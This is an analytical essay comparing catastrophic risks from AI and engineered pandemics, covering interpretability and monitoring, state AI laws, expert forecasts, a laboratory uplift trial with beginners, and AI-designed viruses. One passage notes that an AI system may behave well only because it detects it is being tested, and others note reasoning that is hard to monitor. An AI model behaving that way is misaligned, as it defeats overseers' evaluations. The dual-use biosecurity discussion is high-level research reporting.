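Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Anthropic's team originally aimed to break a model down into parts that people could understand and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

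The change was also a response to more capable models. Developers can often catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The fact that two leading teams gave up the same long-term aim suggests that the full problem is less tractable than they had hoped, though both think they can make progress on parts of it.

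Regulation can require developers to do safety work they might otherwise skip. Three American states have passed laws covering the largest developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models.

| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
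| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to New York, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million. A fine of at most 0.2% of annual revenue is a weak deterrent on its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. Audits may matter more than fines, because outsiders would not have to rely only on what a company publishes about itself. All three laws mainly require companies to disclose and follow procedures, and none requires a developer to prove that people could keep its most capable model under control.

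#### Why progress is hard to measure

A respirator that filters 99% of particles in a test will still filter them if a hostile person knows about the test, whereas an AI system may behave well only because it has detected the test. Monitoring could help reveal this, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

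Interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using it to demonstrate that a model is misaligned but thinks that failing to do so "tells us little". Nanda does not expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he still thinks interpretability is worth funding for earlier systems.

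A safety team can therefore count the faults it finds but not the ones it misses. Biologists cannot measure the risk of extinction directly either, but they can track infections, deaths and days of warning, which are better established as intermediate measures than anything AI researchers have.

#### What competition prevents

A safeguard reduces risk only if developers use it, and one that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable puts the developers who use it at a disadvantage. Suppose a new method removes 90% of the danger from any model trained with it, but developers responsible for a third of the total danger refuse to adopt it. The total danger then falls by only 60%, and by less if those developers gain customers from the ones that adopted the method.

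Governments have a similar problem. A state AI law can bind companies that do business in the state but not a laboratory in another country, and national governments may resist strict rules if they fear a rival will take the lead. A respirator stockpile protects the country that buys it even if no other country does the same. But some biological defences, including DNA screening and the prevention of mirror life, fail if one supplier or laboratory refuses to take part.

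Competition encourages some AI safety work. Customers want systems that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so companies have a commercial reason to make models behave well in everyday use. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### Where the formula can mislead

#### Returns that do not diminish smoothly

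The formula favours neglected problems because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Others have since funded most of that work, and today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life saved.

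Cotton-Barratt gave a more general argument about research. Suppose a field has about equal numbers of problems that cost around $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to solve, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Each tenfold increase in spending then solves a similar number of additional problems, so each doubling does about the same amount of good. He noted that new drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, because their number rose steadily while research spending grew exponentially, but cautioned that this could have other causes.

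Individual projects often do not follow this pattern, even if the field as a whole does. Twice as many respirators protect about twice as many workers, until every worker has one. Half the money needed for a vaccine factory may produce no vaccine. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, since early researchers may make it easier for others to join. The formula cannot be applied to a problem with no resources, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work affects the value of new work, which also covers cases where returns are constant or rising.

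#### Guesses about tractability

80,000 Hours used to score tractability qualitatively. In 2017 it redefined the term as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The units now cancel, but the number is no easier to estimate. Past spending can provide an estimate for malaria or HIV, but when a solution requires a new idea, 80,000 Hours says scores usually rest on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

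No such survey supports a precise figure for AI safety. One researcher might guess that doubling the resources would remove 10% of the risk, and another 0.1%. That hundredfold disagreement equals four points, the gap 80,000 Hours needs to be reasonably confident about a ranking.

The formula is also circular, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows how much good an extra dollar does. It is still useful if the factors are easier to estimate separately than together. When researchers can estimate the cost of a specific project, as Blueprint Biosecurity did for respirators, they can skip the formula and compare that cost directly with the expected benefit.

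#### What counts as spending on the problem

How neglected biological risk is depends on what spending people count. 80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. US biodefence spending alone rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. But in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an older profile for 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis counted only as much of the spending as he judged useful against the worst biological disasters, and arrived at roughly $1 billion a year.

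The larger figure is 130 times the smaller, a difference of 4.2 points. AI has the same problem, because work that makes a commercial product more reliable may or may not help prevent a loss of control.

Analysts can avoid the worst errors by using the same definition of each problem throughout. Doubling $130 billion would pay for a lot of public health work that also helps against an engineered pathogen, whereas doubling $1 billion would not. An analyst who judges neglectedness by the small figure and tractability by the large one will make biology look far too promising. A narrow problem can also look better than a broad one simply because the analyst has picked the most promising part of a field. Comparing "respirators for essential workers" with "AI safety" would favour biology for this reason.

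#### Work that makes things worse

All three factors are normally positive, but safety work can do harm. At Anthropic, the team that studies alignment also develops the personality of the company's commercial assistant. A discovery that makes a model more obedient may make it safer, but it may also increase sales, which fund a more capable model. Suppose a project removes 1% of the risk from AI but brings dangerous systems forward by a year, and an extra year of preparation would have removed 2%. The project then increases the risk overall.

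In biology, the main concern is information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm. Lewis says that some research, such as searching for the most dangerous changes someone could make to a pathogen, may be "better not done at all", and certainly not in public. He is more confident about work that mainly helps defenders, such as disease surveillance, faster development of countermeasures and methods for tracing an attack to its source. He warns that sending many talented people to explore biological dangers without good direction could do more harm than good. Some questions in biology may therefore be neglected for a good reason, even though neglect raises their priority under the formula.

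Secrecy also has drawbacks. Scientists warned the public about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, and 80,000 Hours considers this one of the biggest recent successes in biosecurity. If they had kept quiet, other laboratories would have continued working towards the same organisms. Restricting biological data can also delay new medicines. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Owens that legitimate scientists could keep access to the most sensitive data under a tiered system. Someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a rule strict enough to exclude dangerous researchers would probably also exclude some useful ones.

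### The priorities of 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving

80,000 Hours considers catastrophic pandemics somewhat less pressing than advanced AI, but "probably not massively less pressing". It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and that AI safety is the more neglected field, although interest has grown rapidly since 2023. It rates biology as more tractable because public health is a larger and better established field, experts agree more about what to do, and several measures are very likely to work. In an older profile, Lewis was more cautious, calling the biological problem "moderately tractable" and expecting no single solution.

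Suppose, for illustration, that AI poses three times as much existential risk as biology, as Ord estimated, and that relevant spending is $500 million a year on AI and $1 billion a year on biology. Biology would then have to be more than six times as tractable for the next dollar to do more good there, because it has a third of the risk and twice the spending. That is demanding but not implausible, given that guesses about AI's tractability can differ a hundredfold.

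Coefficient Giving also uses importance, neglectedness and tractability to choose its causes, though less formally. Its decision to expand both fields, with more money for AI, is broadly consistent with the ranking by 80,000 Hours, because a large funder can support both and move money between them as the best opportunities in one run out, while a person can usually work on only one or two problems. 80,000 Hours also tells readers not to choose by ranking alone. A biologist who would be excellent at pandemic prevention and mediocre at AI research should probably stay in biology, since the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as a typical person in it.

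*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. If so, the case for working on AI is weaker, because neglectedness is one of AI's two advantages over biology. Thorstad's doubts about extinction from engineered pathogens strengthen that case for anyone concerned mainly with extinction, because they imply a smaller biological risk. They matter much less to someone who also wants to prevent another pandemic like Covid-19, because respirators, early detection and better health systems would help against that too.

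## When AI helps cause a biological catastrophe

Suppose attackers get help from an AI model with laboratory work, make a dangerous pathogen and start a pandemic. A specialist in AI risk would call this misuse of AI, and a specialist in biological risk would call it an engineered pandemic. Both would be right, so anyone who compares the two risks has to decide where to count it.

### Counting the same pandemic twice

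Suppose one study puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, including catastrophic engineered pandemics that AI helps cause, and another puts the chance of any catastrophic engineered pandemic at 4%. If AI would play a part in half of those pandemics, 2 percentage points appear in both figures, and subtracting them from the 14% sum gives a total of 12%.

That 12% consists of 8 points for AI catastrophes without a pathogen, 2 points for AI-assisted pandemics and 2 points for engineered pandemics without AI. Counting the AI-assisted pandemics as AI risk instead of synthetic biology risk widens the gap between the two from 4 points to 8 but doesn't change the total.

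| Counting rule | AI | Biology | AI compared with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weapon: a pathogen does the killing, so it counts as biology | 8% | 4% | 2 times |
| By enabling tool: AI made it possible, so it counts as AI | 10% | 2% | 5 times |
| Under both | 10% | 4% | 2.5 times |

Two analysts who agree about every possible event could therefore report that AI is twice as dangerous as biology, or five times.

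A third rule is to classify a pandemic by which intervention would have prevented it. Suppose that, of the 2 shared points, only safeguards on AI models could prevent 0.5, only biological defences could prevent 1, and either could prevent the remaining 0.5. Work on AI could then prevent up to 9 points of risk, and work on biology up to 3.5. These add up to more than 12 because the 0.5 points that either could prevent are counted twice. This is fine as long as nobody treats the sum as the total risk.

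The best rule for counting AI-assisted pandemics depends on who is using the estimate. A health ministry should count catastrophes by the weapon used, because it needs the same respirators and vaccines however the attackers learned their methods. An AI developer needs to know about all the harm its models could enable. A funder should ask what each kind of work would prevent. Anyone who publishes estimates can help all three by listing AI-assisted pandemics separately.

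Counting by tool also requires a definition of assistance. Biologists already use AI to search the literature and edit grant applications, and if that counted as assistance, almost every future engineered pandemic would be an AI catastrophe. A stricter test is whether the pandemic would have happened without AI. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this kind of test to attackers who act alone. It combines historical cases with expert judgement to model what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a fairly complex virus and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. By this test, AI would account for 0.85 of the 1.0 percentage points.

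Accidents are harder to assign. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase the amount and speed of biological work and bring in hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories, which may lead to more accidents. If one of those accidents started a pandemic, it would involve no misuse or malfunction of AI, yet the work might never have happened without AI.

Many writers don't state the rule they use to classify these catastrophes. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes biological misuse as "an existential risk of AI", which classifies the risk by the tool used. AI's two-thirds share of catastrophic risk in the LEAP survey also depends partly on whether each expert counted AI-assisted pandemics as an AI risk.

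### The 2025 survey of experts

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates to suppose that AI had gained various abilities.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
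|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, though most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Given that result, the experts' own answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5%, five times their starting estimate.

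There are reasons not to take these forecasts so literally. The experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI passed a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, though the second would be far more alarming. Small differences between the scenarios therefore probably mean little. People may also attach less importance to a test once a model has passed it and no epidemic has followed. A later survey of different forecasters by the same institute still produced a median of 0.3% for 2028, although o3's result was public by then.

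An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far below the threshold used in most of this comparison, the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 8,000 times as high. AI could make smaller epidemics five times as likely without increasing the likelihood of the largest ones as much, particularly if it mainly helps unskilled people copy known pathogens.

The experts estimated that the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. One restricts AI models and the other restricts the sale of DNA, so the survey gives no basis for crediting the whole reduction to either field. The experts' scenario also assumed that the most capable models would stay under their developers' control, which is hard to ensure when several companies publish models for anyone to download and modify.

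### A laboratory trial with beginners

A written test measures what a model knows, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. Uplift is the difference a tool makes to what someone can do. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear how much uplift this would give a beginner.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial on this question. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological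 requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The laboratory gave them equipment, materials and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

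AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, and did so about six days sooner than the other group, where 55% succeeded. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

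Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected.

#### How the result changed forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

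| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from such small groups.

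Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The survey defined an outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. They put it at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI still gave no large uplift. The risk rose much less than the fivefold increase in the success rate, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a reason to kill people.

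These scenarios give a rough idea of how much of the risk might overlap. If the yearly risk is *r*<sub>0</sub> without a given AI ability and *r*<sub>1</sub> with it, AI's share of the risk is (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / *r*<sub>1</sub>.

| Scenario | Without the ability | With it | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's model of lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |
| 2025 survey: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
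| Forecasts after the trial: fivefold uplift for beginners | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |

In all three cases, the share is above the half assumed in the first example. But nobody has measured how the ability assumed in each case affects real attackers, and the only large laboratory trial found no clear uplift.

### Later models and more skilled users

The trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues say its results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry a project through from start to finish. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help.

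Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. The forecasters expected one to find a success rate of only 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation published in November, is the closest thing to a repeat. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models to find out what had gone wrong.

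The reanalysis focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical work was about 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

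The AI models had often given bad advice about the choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models also cope better with badly written questions. These improvements make a larger uplift more likely in a future trial, but they don't show how large it would be. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work than the others, in which case good advice would help the rest less than the 41% suggests.

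AI already makes a large difference to work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that the beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

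Chan and colleagues expect AI to give experts mainly speed and help with troubleshooting, while people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A state programme might improve by only a small percentage, but from a much higher starting point. The Active Site trial gives almost no information about experts or people with some university training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting now to test ways of measuring expert uplift, and ideally repeating trials every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

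### Practical skill as a barrier

Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Many biologists think the need for these skills is the main thing stopping an untrained person with a chatbot from making a weapon. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina takes this view in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She accepts that AI speeds up reading, design and planning, but expects physical work with pathogens to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She also thinks the natural trade-off between lethality and spread is very hard to overcome.

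Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think misuse would depend mostly on the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

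The trial supports part of each argument. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in 15 completed all three core tasks, even with every material provided.

Machines could make some manual skill unnecessary. In November 2026 scientists in Shanghai described a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments on DNA and run the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some equipment failures. The laboratory's demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Automation like this moves the expertise from the person who requests an experiment to the people who run the laboratory. These operators could check what each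 customer wants, so automated laboratories might also help stop misuse.

Kaelber (2026) studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in his own work. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, he argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, but cannot invent entirely new ones or replace the supplies needed to make a virus. His best evidence that this work is getting easier comes from protein design. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, but about half did by 2025, so a small team can now do work that once required a large one.

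*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The result doesn't show how large an increase they expect, because "meaningfully" could cover anything from a slight rise to the fivefold one in the 2025 survey.

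### The AI-designed viruses of 2026

In August 2026 a team at Stanford University reported in *Science* that it had used AI to design complete viruses and grown them in a laboratory. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The model was trained on genetic sequences, roughly as a chatbot is trained on text. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 of its designs worked.

Researchers disagree about how new these viruses were. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in viruses of this kind, answers "not really" in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026). The team had given the model extra training on close relatives of the virus it wanted, then prompted it with the beginning of that virus's sequence. The blogger compares this to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and calling the result original poetry. Chan and colleagues cite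 other work that also found the designs stayed close to known sequences. A slightly altered pathogen can still be dangerous, however, and the researchers who did that work did not think the similarity removed the safety concern.

The Stanford work is still several steps from a virus that could cause a human pandemic. A virus that infects bacteria is much simpler than one that has to enter human cells, escape the immune system and spread between people. Chan and colleagues found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence while that is still true.

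### Five cases and the limits of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research by users of its Claude models (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how viruses evade the immune system, and two involved toxins. The users had hidden their locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Some of the work had links to state or military institutions.

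Jetelina cites the cases as evidence that people are already trying to use AI to do harm. Anthropic instead describes the users as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers. It calls the cases evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of dual-use research by people who evade its controls. The two toxin cases could not have led to a pandemic, because toxins do not spread from person to person.

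These cases also show why it is difficult to count catastrophes by the tool used. In one, the researcher used older models, mostly for clerical help with data analysis and study planning. If that research caused an outbreak, an analyst could list it as an AI-assisted catastrophe, even though the laboratory, the samples and most of the expertise had nothing to do with AI.

Anthropic's main safeguard is a classifier, an automated filter that blocks requests about the most dangerous biological work. It blocked the request that led to the first investigation. It let most of the toxin research through by design, because it is meant to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A filter that blocked everything with a possible harmful use would also block much of medicine. Anthropic therefore wants to limit its most advanced biological abilities to users whose identity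 and institution it has checked. Banning accounts is a weaker measure, because the operator in the first case regained access within days.

Safeguards on chatbots also do little about specialised tools for designing proteins and genomes. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open for anyone to copy. The developers of one leading genetic model left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but another team restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training. Experts in the 2025 survey expected safeguards to reduce risk greatly, but that may be too optimistic for these tools, so physical controls such as screening DNA orders become more important.

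### AI as a defence

AI could also make biological catastrophes less likely. In June 2026 an experimental vaccine against several coronaviruses passed its first human trial. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, calls it the first vaccine designed completely with AI to reach that stage. It appeared safe and produced an immune response to more than one coronavirus, but the trial was too early to show whether it prevents disease. A vaccine that covered a whole family of viruses could be ready before a new member of the family appeared.

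AI can also help with earlier detection, and companies that sell DNA could use it to judge what an ordered sequence would do. This could help them catch harmful sequences that AI can redesign to look unfamiliar to older screening software.

Kaelber expects AI to deliver cures before it causes harm, because AI tools are rapidly getting better at designing traditional medicines and gene therapies, just as the first personalised drugs are reaching clinics. But vaccines also have to go through trials and production, which AI speeds up less than design, while an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Defenders therefore benefit most from work they finish before an outbreak, such as broad vaccines and detection systems.

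AI's overall effect on biological risk depends on how much it helps cause outbreaks and how much it helps contain them. Suppose AI doubles the chance that someone starts a dangerous outbreak (*c* in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues), but also halves the chance that the outbreak becomes global (*g*) through faster detection and better vaccines. The risk of a global catastrophe stays the same. An analyst who classifies outbreaks by the tool that enabled them would count every outbreak AI assisted but none of the pandemics it helped prevent.

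Spending can also be counted twice. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine and treatment development. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing credits and access to their models. An analyst could count this money under AI safety, biosecurity or both, and the choice would affect which field looks neglected.

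## How the criteria are combined into a ranking, and why rankings disagree

After deciding whether to count a pandemic that AI helped cause under AI or synthetic biology, analysts still have to combine scale, probability, timing and cost into one ranking. Some compare how likely each risk is to cause a disaster above a chosen size. Others multiply probability by deaths, consider only extinction, place each risk on a grid, or estimate how much good an extra dollar would do.

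### The same figures under different rules

The table gives the chance that the death toll of the deadliest disaster of each kind before 2100 falls within a given range. The figures are illustrative. In the lower two rows, they match or fall between the medians of superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, except for the natural extinction figure, which those groups put at 0.01% or less. The top row is an assumption, because the tournament had no comparable forecast for AI. That row's high figure for natural pandemics reflects the death tolls of 1918 and Covid-19. Pandemics that AI helps cause count as pandemics.

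| Deaths | Deaths assumed in the calculation | AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million to 800 million | 50 million | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| More than 800 million, with survivors | 1.5 billion | 2% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |

A short horizon also requires an assumption about timing. The next table spreads the pandemic risk evenly up to 2100 and puts 4% of the AI risk in the first five years. The 4% comes from the LEAP survey, where the median expert's forecast for 2030 under slow AI progress was 4% of the forecast for 2100.

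| Ranking rule | AI | Engineered pandemics | Pandemics of every origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2100 | 6% | 7% | 54% |
| Chance of more than 800 million deaths by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 112 million | 25 million | 64 million |
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths within five years | 0.24% | 0.5% | 5% |
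| Chance of more than 800 million deaths within five years | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Chance of extinction within five years | 0.04% | 0.007% | 0.007% |

The ranking depends on the death threshold. At 10 million deaths, an engineered pandemic is slightly more likely than an AI disaster, and pandemics of all origins combined are nine times as likely. Above 800 million, an AI disaster is more likely than either. The slight lead of engineered pandemics at 10 million depends entirely on the assumed top row, but pandemics of all origins would still be more likely than an AI disaster even if that row changed a lot.

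Including natural pandemics doubles the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 800 million people. Pandemics then rank above AI over the next five years, because more of the AI risk comes later, but AI still ranks higher by 2100. Rapid AI progress would put AI back above pandemics over the next five years. In that LEAP scenario, the forecast for 2030 was 10% of the forecast for 2100, which would raise AI's five-year risk from 0.12% to 0.3%.

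#### Expected deaths and extinction

Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths and adding the results gives expected deaths. By this measure AI ranks well ahead of engineered pandemics, but about 70% of AI's total comes from the 1% chance of extinction. If that chance were below about 0.4% and nothing else changed, pandemics of every origin would rank first. The superforecasters' median estimate of that chance was 0.38%, so reasonable people could disagree about the ranking even if they agreed on every other figure.

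The economist Martin Weitzman described the general problem in his dismal theorem. Larger disasters are less likely but do more damage. If probability doesn't fall fast enough as damage rises, the most extreme and least understood cases dominate the calculation. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, cite this as a reason ordinary economic assessment fails for extreme catastrophes.

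Counting future people makes the extreme cases matter even more. With the 10<sup>16</sup> future life-years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, extinction outweighs everything else, and ranking by expected harm becomes almost the same as ranking by the chance of extinction. That simpler rule gives no weight to a disaster that kills 4 billion people and leaves the rest able to recover. Analysts who use it also give natural pandemics almost no weight, usually arguing that humanity has survived natural hazards throughout its long history. Baum (2022) finds flaws in this argument and thinks the risk of natural catastrophe may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found.

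These death-based rules give no weight to AI systems ruling permanently without killing anyone. For people who mainly fear that outcome, all the AI figures in the table are too low.

#### Grids and extra dollars

On a likelihood-and-impact grid, an analyst scores each risk separately for probability and harm. The British government's grid has five levels for each. Its likelihood levels are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%.

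If every disaster in the example counts as catastrophic, AI and engineered pandemics fall in the same square of the grid, because their five-year chances of 0.24% and 0.5% are both in the second likelihood level. The chance of a pandemic of any origin is on the border between the third and fourth. The grid has no severity level above catastrophic, so it doesn't show the tenfold difference in extinction risk between AI and engineered pandemics.

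Even a detail such as the assessment period can change a risk's ranking. The British government assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. If all engineered pandemics were deliberate, their two-year chance would be just under 0.2%, and they would drop to the lowest likelihood level, below AI, even though the danger would be no smaller.

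Ranking by benefit per extra dollar also requires figures for spending and tractability. Suppose again that the world spends $500 million a year on relevant AI work and $1 billion on relevant biological work. If benefit is measured by expected deaths, work on engineered pandemics does more good per extra dollar only if it is more than nine times as tractable as AI work. If the same work protected people equally well against natural pandemics, that threshold would fall to about 3.5 times. For someone who counts only extinction, it would rise to 20 times. Since estimates of tractability for AI safety can differ a hundredfold, this method can rank either field first.

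### Four published comparisons

The organisations that publish comparisons use different rules, and some don't combine the criteria at all.

| Comparison | Basis | Horizon | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Uher | Mainly published estimates of extinction risk | About a century | First of four | Second, by the figures they cite |
| RAND | Consequences, likelihood and quality of evidence, side by side | 30 years | Not ranked | Not ranked |
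| World Economic Forum | Average severity in a survey | 2 and 10 years | 30th, then 5th | Infectious diseases 27th, then 22nd |
| UK National Risk Register | Likelihood and impact | 2 or 5 years | In a separate assessment | Catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% |

#### An academic ranking

Noy and Uher are economists who wanted their profession to pay more attention to extreme risks. They compare solar storms, very large volcanic eruptions, high-mortality pandemics and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. They conclude that AI most likely poses the highest "global catastrophic and existential risk" of the four.

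The existential half of that conclusion follows from their sources. The 2008 Oxford survey and Ord's estimates both put AI ahead of engineered pandemics.

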